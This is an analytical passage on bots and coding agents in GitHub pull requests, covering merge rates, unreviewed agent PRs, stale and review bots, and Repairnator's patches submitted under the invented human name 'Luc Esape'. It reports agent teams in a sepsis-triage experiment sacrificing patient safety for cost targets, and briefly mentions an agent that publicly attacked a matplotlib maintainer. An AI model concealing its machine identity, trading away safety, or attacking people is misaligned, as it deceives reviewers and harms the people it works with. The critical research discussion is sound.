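The 37% merge rate for bots across GitHub seems to conflict with the 70% that He and colleagues found for Dependabot's regular updates. Both figures count open pull requests as unmerged, so something else must explain the difference.

Part of it comes from the mix of bots. Two Dependabot accounts opened about 62% of the bots' requests in the GitHub-wide data, and a bot called Pull opened another 15%, about a million. Pull is for people who keep a fork, their own copy of someone else's project. When the original changes, Pull opens a pull request on the copy and, by default, resets the copy to match the original. No maintainer has to decide anything, so these requests are almost no evidence of whether people accept bots' work.

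However, the mix of bots cannot be the whole explanation. About 2.56 million bot requests were merged, while the two Dependabot accounts opened about 4.25 million. Even if every merged request had come from Dependabot, its merge rate would have been only 60%. Dependabot's merge rate must therefore have been lower in the GitHub-wide data than in the projects He and colleagues studied.

The choice of projects probably accounts for much of this. He and colleagues left out forks, projects without regular activity, and projects with fewer than ten stars (GitHub users' bookmarks) or fewer than ten merged Dependabot requests. The GitHub-wide data included abandoned projects and personal experiments, where a bot may keep opening requests that nobody reads. The periods also differ, because He and colleagues studied only the built-in Dependabot, which GitHub released the day after the GitHub-wide data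 ends.

Superseded requests, which a bot closes because it has opened one for a newer version, can widen the gap further. Suppose a library has a new release every week. A maintainer who merges each update as it arrives will merge four out of four in a month. Another, who looks only at the end of the month, will find that the bot has closed the first three and will merge only the newest. Both projects finish the month with the same version, but their merge rates are 100% and 25%. Slow or inactive projects will have more superseded requests, so the merge rate partly measures how quickly people respond.

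The merge rate for Dependabot's security updates depends heavily on which pull requests are counted. Alfadel and colleagues collected 15,243, of which maintainers had merged 8,506, or 56%. Their published figure of 65% excludes the 2,240 that were still open. About half of the closed but unmerged requests had been superseded, and excluding those too raises the rate to roughly 79%.

Another 30% of the unmerged requests closed because the project already had the update, often because someone had made it by hand. If these count as successes, the figure rises to about 92%. The 56% figure is the share of the bot's requests that led directly to a merge. The figures nearer 92% are more useful for judging how often maintainers rejected an update they still needed.

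### The ownership gap with coding agents

Coding agents' pull requests also close without any apparent review. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 unmerged requests from five agents. In 228 (38%), no person had meaningfully interacted with the request before it closed. This was the most common pattern, ahead of duplicate work and failed tests. In a separate sample of 353 rejected requests, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found no visible reason for 117 (33%).

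An ownership gap could explain many of these cases, but a maintainer may also have read the change and rejected it without comment, or the person who started the agent may have been experimenting and lost interest.

Reviewers say ownership matters more to them when an AI wrote the change. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries. Of these, 29.3% said unclear ownership was a reason to pause a review when an AI was the author, compared with 14.6% when a person was. Unlike the students, who claimed to treat both alike, 64.9% of the practitioners said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones.

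These answers may not predict what reviewers do. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept changes labelled as human or AI work, and the label had no statistically supported effect. The students also judged simple changes from a bot they had come to know, while the practitioners described AI-written changes in general.

The same survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the gap can be on the contributor's side as well. Respondents were more willing to review an AI-written change if it was limited in scope and came with evidence beyond passing tests, a contributor who answered questions and an identifiable person to maintain the code after it was merged. Naming a reviewer, as the students wanted, would not provide someone to maintain the code. Reviewers also have more work, with 77.8% of respondents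 reporting more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

### When the whole team consists of agents

Some projects now use another agent as the reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) looked at agents' pull requests in popular repositories. Among those with any recorded review, agents alone reviewed 58.77% and people alone reviewed 10.14%. Maintainers may have read more pull requests without commenting. Still, the figures are a reason to ask whether agents also leave work to one another.

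*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but behaved less in line with the values their developers had trained into them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why. In its main experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

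The agents had to choose between safety and cost because nobody could meet both goals. The test covered 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100, or $1,445.

A single agent usually favoured safety more than a team did. Each team had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, and the manager gave each programmer one part of the program. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two.

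Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' records to see whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for the three behaviours. This fits diffusion of responsibility but doesn't prove it, because teams that tested their programs may have differed in other ways.

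Telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did adding reviewers, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Naming one programmer agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the score by 26 points on average, though the effect varied across models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager, which raised the score by 32 points.

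The results were less clear when agents built a program to recommend news articles. Combining the safety lead with the specification still worked best, but diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

The failure of the agent reviewers suggests that naming a reviewer is not enough if that reviewer can only comment on one part of the work. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the lead's success to knowing the goal for the whole system and having the authority to pursue it. A student reviewer who was afraid to merge would have lacked that authority in practice, even with the job title. An agent can have that authority, but a person or an organisation must still be accountable for a missed case of sepsis.

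## Repairnator, a repair bot under a human name

In 2018, maintainers received bug fixes from Luc Esape without being told that they came from a program, unlike the students who worked with Refactoring-Bot, who knew that Samantha Bo was one. Luc's GitHub account had a profile picture and described him as a software engineer at a research lab, and he looked like a keen junior developer. Researchers in France and Sweden had invented him as a cover for Repairnator, a bot that tries to repair faulty programs.

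In *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator*, Monperrus, Urli and colleagues (2018) wanted to show that a bot could compete with human programmers. To meet that standard, the bot had to find a fix before a human did, and a human developer had to think the fix good enough to merge permanently. The second condition led the researchers to give the bot a human name, because they expected developers to hold a known bot to a higher standard.

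### From a failed build to a pull request

Repairnator worked on Java projects that used Travis CI, a continuous integration service. Each round of compiling and testing is called a build, and a build fails if the code doesn't compile or a test doesn't pass. *How to Design a Program Repair Bot?* (Urli, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes what the bot did after a build failed.

Repairnator looked for builds with at least one failed test, downloaded the same version of the code and ran the tests again to see whether the failure recurred. From February to December 2017, it reproduced 3,551 of 11,523 failures, or 31%. More than a third of the attempts ended because the code would not compile on the researchers' machines, for example when it needed a particular version of Java.

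If the failure did recur, repair programs searched for a patch, a small change to the code. They use the tests as the definition of correct behaviour, so they look for any change that makes the failing test pass without making another one fail. One of them, NPEFix, deals with null pointer errors, which occur when a program tries to use an object that isn't there. For example, if a program tries to calculate the length of a customer's name when nobody has entered one, a patch might make it skip that step.

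A patch can pass the tests and still be wrong, which researchers call overfitting. In a project called jcodemodel, one function was supposed to stop early if it received no value. Repairnator replaced that check with one for whether an object was equal to itself, which is always true, so the function would have stopped early every time. The failing test passed only because the function no longer did its job.

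For this reason, a team member, the patch analyst, had to check every patch before anyone outside the team saw it. The analyst first looked at whether the project's developers had already proposed a fix. If they had not, the analyst checked that the patch removed the failure and then that it was not overfitting. Only patches that passed these checks became pull requests from Luc.

In the 2017 run, none did. The bot found patches for 15 failures, but the team judged all the patches to be overfitting. Monperrus and colleagues add that some came too late. The bot had usually started only every four hours, so for 2018 the researchers had it follow Travis CI's builds as they happened.

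### Five merged patches

Repairnator's first success came on 12 January 2018. At 12:28 pm a change to GeoWebCache, a program that stores map images, triggered a build, which failed two minutes later with errors in two tests. The bot detected the failure at 1:08 and found a patch at 1:18. At 1:35 a member of the Repairnator team approved the patch for submission. The developer merged it at 2:10 and wrote, "Weird, I thought I already fixed this", followed by thanks.

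The episode took an hour and 42 minutes, including ten minutes to search for a patch. The team member spent at most 17 minutes on the check, and the developer took 35 minutes to respond. The developer's comment suggests that he or she already knew about the fault and may have fixed it elsewhere, but it is little evidence of how closely the developer read Luc's patch.

Developers merged four more of Luc's patches by the end of June 2018. Monperrus and colleagues say the bot produced all five patches before a human had written a fix. In *Repairnator patches programs automatically* (2019), they call the merges a milestone for research on automatic program repair.

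The merges reflect the patch analyst's work as well as the bot's. In the 2017 run, the bot had produced more than 1,300 alternative patches for 15 build failures, including 624 for one of them. The analysts had spared maintainers from reading any of these patches.

The October 2018 announcement of the results left out how many patches the team had submitted that year, so readers could not calculate a merge rate. Help Net Security's *Repairnator bot finds software bugs, successfully submits patches* (2018) pointed out that Monperrus had not given the number of misses. In the forum discussion of Boing Boing's *A bot has been finding bugs and submitting patches for them* (2018), one commenter accused the team of sending thousands of pull requests. Another replied that there was no evidence of this and guessed that the team had sent fewer than 50.

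The criticism of the patches themselves is harder to dismiss. Several Boing Boing commenters who had read them complained that they avoided null pointer errors without addressing why the object was missing. One thought the first patch was reasonable but the second clearly wrong, because the missing value could only have come from a fault elsewhere in the program. Such a patch stops the test from failing, when that failure would have led someone to the real problem. The same commenter warned that skipping a crashing step in code that checks passwords could let people in without a password.

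These opinions come from strangers on a forum, and the developers who merged the patches presumably knew their code better. But those developers may have had little at stake. The GeoWebCache patch went to one developer's personal copy of the project, and the commenter described two of the other repositories as exercise code.

### The reason for the disguise

Monperrus and colleagues justified the false name by citing an experiment on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. For *Among the Machines* (2016), Murgia, Janssens and colleagues built a bot that answered questions about error messages from git, the program that most projects use to record changes to their code. The bot first posed as a human, then ran again with a name and picture that showed it was a machine. People reacted quite differently to the two versions, and Urli and colleagues summarise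 the result by saying that developers had much more confidence in the "human". *MSRBot* (2019), a paper about another question-answering bot, likewise says that the Stack Overflow bot performed well but met resistance once people knew it was a bot.

The experiment is a limited guide to pull requests. One run followed the other, so the two versions presumably answered different questions from different people, which could account for some of the difference. An answer on a website is also easier to try out than a code change. Someone with a git error can type the suggested command and see whether the error goes away, while a maintainer who merges a patch may have to maintain it for years. Nevertheless, Monperrus and colleagues cite the study for the general claim that engineers accept contributions less readily from bots than from people, even when they are identical. Later evidence is mixed.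 The experiment with 385 developers mentioned earlier found no clear effect from labelling a change as AI work.

Even if developers are biased against bots, a human name doesn't make the test neutral. One of the Boing Boing commenters argued that when a programmer submits a fix, the reviewer can usually assume the programmer looked for the cause of the fault, and this seems right. Repairnator had looked only for a change that passed the tests. A reviewer who knew this would have good reason to spend longer on the cause, so a higher standard for the bot could be good trust calibration rather than prejudice. The human name shielded the patches from this justified scrutiny as well as from unfair suspicion.

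The human name affects what the five merges show about the quality of the patches. The researchers defined a good patch as one that a developer would merge, but the developers who merged these believed that a human engineer had written them. They may have done so partly because they thought Luc had diagnosed the fault.

The researchers also submitted no patches from a declared bot to compare with Luc's, so they could not tell whether the disguise made any difference. They proposed none of their 2017 patches to anyone, though the same commenter believed that they had submitted patches from a declared bot that year and that maintainers had refused them.

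A useful comparison would have needed a fairly large number of patches. Suppose the researchers had submitted 12, randomly assigning six to Luc's name and six to Repairnator's, and maintainers had merged four of Luc's and one of Repairnator's. That would be weak evidence of bias, because if the name had no effect and five of the 12 were going to be merged regardless, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would still occur about 24% of the time.

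### What the maintainers had reason to know

The maintainers had agreed to review a code change and unknowingly became subjects in an experiment. They may have been patient with Luc because a junior developer who is treated kindly might come back and help with the project. A maintainer who later found a problem with a patch would have wanted to ask its author about it.

After the experiment, the researchers added a note to each pull request that began, "Full-disclosure, this pull-request was part of a scientific experiment". In a Boing Boing discussion of an article from 19 October 2018, a commenter said the notes were five days old. If so, the GeoWebCache developer waited about nine months to learn that Luc was a bot. Part of that delay served the experiment, because disclosing earlier could have exposed Luc while the bot was still submitting patches. But the run ended in June, and there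 was no obvious reason to wait until the autumn.

In a November 2018 interview with Peter Ardell, Monperrus said that some software engineers reacting to the news were very impressed, while others found the patches very basic. Monperrus was talking about engineers in general and did not report what the five who had merged the patches thought.

The researchers could have reduced the bias without deceiving anyone about the experiment. For example, they could have asked maintainers in advance whether they would agree to receive patches from both people and a bot without knowing which were which. Maintainers who agreed might have read every patch more carefully than usual, making the results a little less natural. That seems a small drawback, but recruiting volunteers would have been difficult because the bot had to respond within minutes to failures in any of thousands of projects.

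Using a real name would have been simpler. One commenter on Slashdot's *Researchers Secretly Deployed A Bot That Submitted Bug-Fixing Pull Requests* argued that a researcher with confidence in the bot would have submitted the patches personally. Another replied that a well-known academic's name would introduce its own bias. That is a fair objection to using Monperrus's name, but the patch analyst, who examined each patch and decided to send it, could have signed instead. The false name hid the analyst as well as the bot.

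The analyst looked at each patch, which partly answers another complaint on Slashdot. The commenter wrote that at least two people normally understand a change, its author and the maintainer, but that here only the maintainer did. However, the analyst was an outsider to the project, and Monperrus and colleagues describe the check as quick, meant to avoid wasting developers' time. A maintainer who thought Luc had written the patch would have assumed he understood the code better than anyone on the team necessarily did.

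Unlike Luc, developers who now submit an agent's work under their own names give maintainers a real person to question, even if they conceal the tool, and that person has a reputation to lose if the work is bad. In Bovens's terms, Luc's maintainers were a forum questioning an actor who did not exist, while the people who could have explained the patch were hidden from them. The research lab on Luc's profile at least gave the maintainers somewhere to complain. A false name with no institution behind it would be worse, especially for a system capable of more than null checks, such as the agent that publicly attacked a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts.

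Disguised bots also make research less reliable. Dey and colleagues found that bots' commits can look very similar to people's and that many bots are not well known, so they built a detector that checks an author's name, commit messages and pattern of commits. An ordinary human name defeats the name check. Researchers who didn't recognize Luc as a bot would count its patches as human work and slightly understate the difference between bots and people.

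### Who could sign for Luc Esape

The false name caused a legal problem in May 2018, when Repairnator found a patch for Eclipse Ditto, a project for managing internet-connected devices. A Ditto developer replied that the project could accept pull requests only from people who had signed the contributor licence agreement of the Eclipse Foundation, which oversees Ditto.

The agreement and the sign-off rules require a promise from the contributor, so they assume that the author is someone who can make one. According to a notice from the Eclipse Foundation, signing the agreement indicates that the contributor understands and accepts the Developer Certificate of Origin, a standard statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code. The foundation also used to require a "Signed-off-by" line in each contribution, with details that matched the named author. A contributors' guide from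 Eclipse Ditto includes a similar request to sign off commits with a matching email address.

Monperrus and colleagues were "puzzled" because a bot cannot sign an agreement and probably has no right to. They asked who owns a bot's contribution and is responsible for it: the operator, the person who implemented the bot, or the designer of the repair algorithm.

Somebody completed the paperwork. The Ditto developer merged the patch and thanked Luc for "going through the Eclipse process". Monperrus and colleagues don't say who signed or under what name. If they signed as Luc, a document meant to identify the contributor named a person who did not exist. If a team member signed under their own name, a human accepted the legal terms while the pull request still credited Luc.

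Their question combines ownership with responsibility, and the two can have different answers. Some commenters on Slashdot argued that nobody owns a machine-produced patch, because copyright protects only creative work. Others thought the designer or programmer might have a claim. Even if nobody owns a patch, the person who chose to submit it can still be asked why.

The operator is the best candidate for that role. The designer of a repair algorithm may never have heard of Ditto, and the bot's programmer may have no say in where others run it. The operator chose the projects, saw the patch and could have held it back. Holding the operator responsible doesn't excuse a designer who hides a known defect, but it gives the maintainers one party to approach first. Another Slashdot commenter made a similar comparison, arguing that the makers of a photo filter are not responsible for the result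 when someone applies it to a picture.

The question had limited practical importance for Repairnator, because the same group built and ran the bot. It matters more for coding agents, where one company may have trained the language model, another may have built the agent around it, and a developer who works for neither may be running it. Sign-off rules for AI-assisted code have to specify which of them makes the promise.

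Repairnator later joined the Eclipse Foundation, whose agreement had caused the trouble. *Eclipse Repairnator* (Monperrus, 2019), the proposal to make the bot an Eclipse project, lists a suitable legal and intellectual property structure as one of the attractions. The foundation accepted the proposal on 3 July 2019. In KTH's *Intelligent bot Repairnator joins Eclipse* (2019), Monperrus explains that companies could now assign engineers to the project on a clean legal footing. This helped people who wanted to contribute to the bot, but it did not settle who is accountable for the patches the bot sends to others.

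### What an explained fix should contain

Luc's pull requests also contained very little information for maintainers. They had a generic title such as "Fix failing build" and a short message written by a team member. One Slashdot commenter who looked at them could not find which failing test each patch was supposed to repair, and thought maintainers would generally welcome a machine's patch if it was openly labeled as one.

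After two years of running the bot, Monperrus (2019) came to a similar view in *Explainable Software Bot Contributions*. A "dry patch" doesn't identify the bug it fixes or doesn't explain its effect on the program. Developers often ignore or reject such patches because they can't understand the code change by itself. Monperrus proposed that a bot should supply the patch with an explanation in words and an example of how the program's behaviour changes. Ideally, it would also explain why it chose this repair over the alternatives, and answer questions.

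The example has to use an input that the original and patched programs handle differently. Suppose a program performs some action if a number is less than 10, and a patch changes this to 10 or less. Both versions act when the number is 3, and neither acts when it is 50. The versions differ only at 10, where the new one acts and the old one does not. A maintainer who sees this can decide in seconds whether 10 should count.

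Monperrus did not test whether explained patches fare better, and the proposed explanations could omit the cause of a fault. A bot could accurately report that a program used to crash when a name was missing and now continues, without identifying why the name was missing. The maintainer would understand the patch but might still merge a fix that hides the real fault. An explanation should therefore also include whether anyone has looked for the cause.

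Monperrus also argued that a good conversation is never anonymous, and that bots should have names and even characters. He suggested modelling them on likeable robots from popular culture, so developers would at least know they were dealing with a machine. But one stated purpose of the friendly names was to make developers more forgiving, which is a milder form of the advantage Luc had. A friendly name doesn't show how often the bot is wrong, which a maintainer needs to know when deciding whether to merge a patch.

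Coding agents can explain a bad change as fluently as a good one, so the most useful part of Monperrus's proposal is now the example of changed behaviour. A maintainer can run it to check whether the description is true.

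## Review bots, the stale bot and the problem of noise

Greenkeeper, Refactoring-Bot and Repairnator opened their own pull requests. Other bots act on pull requests that people open, so the first reply a contributor gets may well come from a bot.

A review bot analyses a proposed change and reports what it finds. Many report test coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. Codecov, for example, comments on each pull request once the tests have passed, giving the rise or fall in coverage and the files that caused it. Other bots report code that breaks a project's style rules. A project can also require a good result before anyone may merge the change.

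GitHub introduced the stale bot in 2017 to handle inactive pull requests and issues. After a set number of days without activity, the bot labels the pull request or issue and comments to warn that it is inactive. If nobody responds within a further period, the bot closes it.

### How bots create noise

Wessel, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Disturb Me*, interviewed 21 people with experience of bots on pull requests, 18 of them maintainers. Twelve complained of noise, meaning bot activity that people find disruptive to their communication or work. The paper's theory, built from these complaints, covers the notification fatigue that Greenkeeper caused and also the damage bots can do to a conversation.

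The theory starts with three kinds of annoying behaviour. Eight interviewees complained that bots acted too often or at bad times, five that bots wrote too much, and four that bots did things nobody had asked for. Timing can matter even for a short, friendly comment. One maintainer said that a welcome message does no harm if it appears a second or two after someone opens a pull request, while they are still looking at the page. If it appears three minutes later, they get a notification, go back expecting a question from a person and find a bot's message.

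Having many bots makes the noise worse. One interviewee described a project where 30 bots commented independently. Each bot's developer might reasonably think one comment per pull request is modest, but the contributor receives all 30. Adding AI reviewers to a project that already has such bots could create the same problem.

People then have more information than they can handle. They miss comments from other people, lose track of a discussion or stop work to check a notification. One interviewee complained of wasting five minutes working out that something was spam. A few bots can produce a large share of the messages. Vaccargiu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of Bot Participation and Emotional Influence in Open-Source Development*, found only 105 bots among 36,875 accounts in ten projects related to Ethereum, a blockchain platform, but those bots posted between 0.06% and 56.9%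 of the comments, depending on the project.

The bot Orthographic Pedant searched GitHub for spelling mistakes and opened pull requests to correct them. The corrections may often have been right, but the maintainers had never agreed to receive them. A bot developer said in an interview that people "want to have agency, they want to have a choice". Someone also had to read each correction, however small. The same objection applies more strongly to uninvited pull requests from coding agents, because a change to how a program works takes much longer to check than a spelling correction.

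Facebook's mention bot, which suggests reviewers for pull requests, caused trouble even for a project that had chosen to install it. A maintainer who no longer worked there began receiving notifications, presumably because the bot chose people from the record of who had written the code. Students in the Refactoring-Bot trial had wanted their bot to name a reviewer in much the same way, but naming someone gives a pull request an owner only if that person still has the job.

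Noise can also come from faults and first installations. When the stale bot recovers from a failure, it posts every comment it missed and closes every request that has passed its deadline. When a project first installs the bot, it comments on every inactive request. The maintainers wanted those comments, but they send a burst of notifications to everyone watching the project.

A detailed explanation from a bot may help a newcomer but be noise to an experienced maintainer who has read it many times. However, one maintainer worried that even one or two long bot comments would discourage newcomers.

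The interviews are good evidence of how bots annoy people, but not of how often. Wessel and colleagues found some participants by searching Twitter for people who had posted about bots, and asked them specifically about challenges. Ten participants later commented on the theory and agreed it was accurate.

### What changed after projects adopted review bots

*Quality Gatekeepers* (2021), a study of 1,194 projects by Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues, found that projects merged more pull requests after adopting review bots. This suggests that the bots did not mainly get in the way. All but four of the projects used Codecov or a similar bot, Coveralls. The study compared the year before adoption with the year after, leaving out the 30 days around adoption because activity might be unstable while people got used to the bot.

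Like He and colleagues in their study of Dependabot, the researchers allowed for the trend that already existed before adoption. Their model was:

log(monthly figure) = a + b × month + c × adopted + d × months since adoption + controls

Here, b is the trend before adoption, c is the sudden jump when the bot arrives and d is the change in the trend afterwards. The controls include the size of the project and the number of new pull requests. Converting the results from the logarithmic scale gives roughly the following changes:

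| | Jump at adoption | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | Up 10% | Rose slightly faster than before |
| Pull requests closed without merging | Down 15% | Fell slightly faster than before |
| Human comments on merged requests | Up 2% | Fell slightly |
| Human comments on unmerged requests | Down 2% | No clear change |
| Time to merge | Up 29% | No clear change |
| Time to close without merging | No clear change | Began to shorten after lengthening |

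Wessel and colleagues conclude that people communicate less after a project adopts a review bot, but the effect is tiny. Comments on merged requests first rose by about 2% and then fell by about 0.2% a month relative to the earlier trend. At that rate, cancelling the initial rise would take nearly a year, so by the end of the study people were commenting about as much as they would have without the bot.

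The researchers told 12 developers the main results and asked them to suggest reasons. Several said the bots had taken over routine remarks. One recalled a maintainer who always had to point out missing tests until a bot did it for her. Another thought people were less likely to argue with a bot about whether tests were necessary. Contributors may also have improved their requests in response to the bot, which would help explain why merging took longer at first. Merged requests contained about 15% more commits just after adoption.

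Eight of the 12 said the bots gave people more confidence in the process. That confidence is helpful if it matches what a coverage report can show. Suppose a function is meant to take 10% off a price but takes off 20%. A test that runs the function without checking the result will pass, and the bot will count the function's lines as covered. A maintainer who merges the change because the report shows 100% coverage trusts the report too much. One interviewee acknowledged this risk, saying "we can get a bit overdependent on bots".

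The increase in merges could therefore mean that contributors sent better code, that maintainers checked it less carefully, or both. The study did not measure how many faults the merged changes contained. It also excluded 272 projects where the bot had stopped commenting by the end of the year. The Dependabot study had a similar bias towards projects that found the bot useful. Other changes made at the same time, such as stricter testing rules, could also explain some of the effects.

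### What the stale bot did to 20 large projects

In June 2016, the maintainers of DefinitelyTyped, a collection of add-ons for the programming language TypeScript, had so many unresolved pull requests that they declared "bankruptcy" and closed every open request from before May. The stale bot lets a project close old requests gradually, without anyone having to decide that the backlog has become unmanageable.

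*Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development* (Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues, 2023) studied 20 large projects that had used Stale bot for at least a year. The projects gave contributors very different amounts of time. Solana, a blockchain project, set the bot to warn after 15 days and close after another seven. Nixpkgs, a software package collection that had more than 2,000 open pull requests, set it to warn after 180 days and never close anything. In an average month, the bot acted on from 2.9% to 70.8% of open pull requests, depending on the project.

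The bot's activity depended mainly on how many days of inactivity the maintainers had chosen to allow, and projects with larger backlogs did not use it more aggressively. An earlier study of 765 projects, which Khatoonabadi and colleagues summarise, found that most never changed the bot's settings after installing it. The original settings may usually have worked well, or maintainers may not have gone back to check them.

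To estimate the bot's effects, the researchers extended each project's earlier trend and compared it with what happened in the first year. In the first month, the projects closed 15% more requests without merging them than the trend predicted, as the bot worked through the backlog. By the end of the year, they had closed 10% fewer and merged 24% fewer. Merges were still increasing, but more slowly than before.

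Reviews seemed to speed up. Requests that maintainers eventually merged had waited 21% less time for a first response than the trend predicted. By the last month, unsuccessful requests took 22% less time to close, as expected when a bot closes them on a schedule.

First responses to merged requests may be faster only because the bot closed the requests that would have waited longest. Suppose reviewers respond to eight of ten good requests after one day and to the other two after 40 days, and eventually merge all ten. The average wait is 8.8 days. If a bot closes the two slow ones on day 37, the average for merged requests drops to one day, although the reviewers have done nothing differently. Khatoonabadi and colleagues suggest that maintainers were concentrating on the requests most likely to succeed. That may also be true, but the figures fit both explanations.

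Most worryingly, the projects had 14% fewer active contributors each month than expected from the earlier trend. Frustration with the bot is a plausible cause, but many of these projects had been growing, and growth can slow for other reasons. Maintainers may also install a stale bot when they are already struggling to answer people, and the lack of answers could drive contributors away even without the bot.

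### Whether closing a request resolves abandonment

A pull request can go quiet because the contributor never answers a reviewer or because no reviewer answers the contributor. A stale bot that measures only inactivity treats both cases alike. Closing the request is reasonable if the contributor has left, because it shows that the work has stopped and someone else can take it over. But if the maintainers never replied, closing it penalizes the contributor for the maintainers' silence.

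The second case seems to be common. In 13 of the 20 projects, the requests the bot acted on had waited noticeably longer for a first response than other requests, and in 19 they had waited longer between responses. Some difference was inevitable, because slow requests are more likely to trigger an inactivity timer. But in 14 projects, the contributors had also added more commits after opening the request, so many had put considerable work into it. An earlier study of five projects, again summarised by Khatoonabadi and colleagues, found that unresponsive maintainers were one of the main reasons for abandonment, along with contributors' lack of time and interest.

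In all 20 projects, the contributors whose requests the bot warned about or closed were also less experienced, having opened fewer earlier requests than others had. Such contributors most need a reviewer's help and have the least reason to stay.

Khatoonabadi and colleagues expected the bot's warnings to restart stalled conversations, but found no significant change in the number of comments. The bot seems to have been better at clearing the list of open requests than at getting people to finish the work. A shorter list still helps maintainers find the requests that need their attention.

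A stale bot shortens the list of open requests, but the shorter list can hide how many people get no answer. Suppose a project ignores 40 requests every month. Without a bot, the list grows by 40 a month until someone notices. With a bot that closes requests after 37 days, the number of ignored requests still open levels off at about 50, no matter how long the problem lasts. Maintainers who use the bot should therefore count the requests it closes before anyone has replied.

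Automatically closing pull requests also weakens accountability. The contributor gets much the same result as a refusal, but nobody has judged the change or can explain what was wrong with it. The maintainers are still answerable for the deadline they chose. A fairer rule would start the timer only after a reviewer has asked the contributor for something.

An inactivity timer would be a poor filter for coding agents' pull requests. An agent can reply to every warning within seconds if its operator tells it to, while a volunteer on holiday may miss the deadline and have their pull request closed.

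### How much autonomy developers want

A bot that acts only when called will make less noise than one that acts unprompted, but it will also save less work. Ghorbani, Cassee and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomy Is An Acquired Taste*, asked developers which they preferred. After interviewing 12 open source developers, they showed 56 other people pairs of invented pull request discussions. In two of the pairs, a bot proposed a correction to someone's code, unprompted in one version and at a developer's request in the other.

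The participants made 62 choices for the bot that waited and 34 for the bot that acted unprompted, and gave 16 neutral answers. People who used GitHub more than once a month were almost evenly split, with 18 choices for the bot that waited and 19 for the other.

Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that more experienced developers tend to prefer more autonomous bots. But the experienced developers were evenly split, which shows acceptance more than preference. "Experienced" here means using GitHub often. Experience with bots had no clear effect, and a model that included years of experience explained the answers less well than one based on GitHub use alone. The sample was small, and 61% of the participants were students.

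The scenarios may also have made people less willing to accept bot autonomy, because the bot's correction failed in both. Nobody mentioned this when explaining their choice, but people might be more willing to let a bot interrupt them if its suggestions were usually good. Trust would be well calibrated if each bot got as much freedom as its record on a given task justified, and a general question about autonomy can't show how much that is.

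Interviewees had strong feelings about bots that made decisions. One said that a newcomer whose first contribution was rejected by a bot would feel much worse than if a person had rejected it, and would leave the project. Another said that having a bot accept a pull request brought less joy, since part of the pleasure came from finally satisfying the reviewers. These comments may help explain how the stale bot could discourage new contributors even when its messages are polite.

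The researchers recommend letting developers adjust how much a bot does without being asked. This is sensible for a bot that helps one person, but on a shared project, people with different preferences receive the same comments, and the maintainers' settings apply to newcomers who had no say in them.

### Designing quieter bots

*Guidelines for Developing Bots for GitHub* (Wessel, Zaidman and colleagues, 2022) turns the complaints about noise into seven guidelines. Bots should give short, well-organised information, present it in a suitable place, and tell people what they can do about a problem. They should make their purpose clear and avoid sounding too human. Developers should let projects control notifications and should document what each setting does.

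A coverage bot that followed this advice would show a pass or fail beside the pull request. If coverage fell, it would suggest a specific change and link to the full report. It might also wait until all the tests had finished before notifying a maintainer, as one participant wanted.

The advice against human-sounding messages conflicts with the survey by Ghorbani and colleagues, whose participants chose a friendly bot 67 times and a purely factual one 36 times. Both could be right, because a survey participant reads a bot's thanks once, while a maintainer may read the same words on every pull request. The preference was much weaker in one of the two scenarios, where 28 people chose the friendly bot and 23 the factual one.

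A project with 30 bots can be noisy even if each bot is well designed. Wessel and colleagues propose a mediator bot that collects and groups the other bots' messages and shows a summary with only the latest result from each. The full messages would go in a separate tab, away from the human discussion. Newcomers would see the information step by step, with links to the project's instructions. The team developed the idea with 32 maintainers, contributors, bot developers and researchers, so it reflects what practitioners say they want. A summary could still hide an important warning, and someone has to decide which messages matter.

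The guidelines also ask GitHub to provide more ways to filter and hide bots' output. Wikipedia goes further and regulates the bots themselves. According to *Don't Disturb Me*, a Wikipedia bot must have "bot" in its username and a page describing what it does, and any member of the community can turn it off. Luc Esape, the false identity behind Repairnator's patches, would have failed the first two requirements. An off switch would also have let maintainers stop unwanted spelling corrections without the operator's cooperation.

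### Whether bots can strengthen a project

*When Bots Join the Team* (Shi and Gong, 2026) compared 2,991 projects in the year before and the year after each adopted its first bot. It found more repeated collaboration and fewer conflicts over code after adoption, so complaints about noise don't show that projects are worse off with bots.

Their measure of repeated collaboration averages two figures. One is the overlap between the people active in a given month and those active in the previous three. The other is the share of that month's contributors who are still active three months later. Bots do not count as contributors. The average score rose from 0.224 to 0.400.

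To measure conflict, Shi and Gong counted cascades, in which contributors repeatedly change lines that someone else has just changed. The rate fell from 0.642 to 0.229 cascades per month of a contributor's activity. Frequent overwriting suggests that people are not coordinating well, though some cascades may only be colleagues correcting mistakes.

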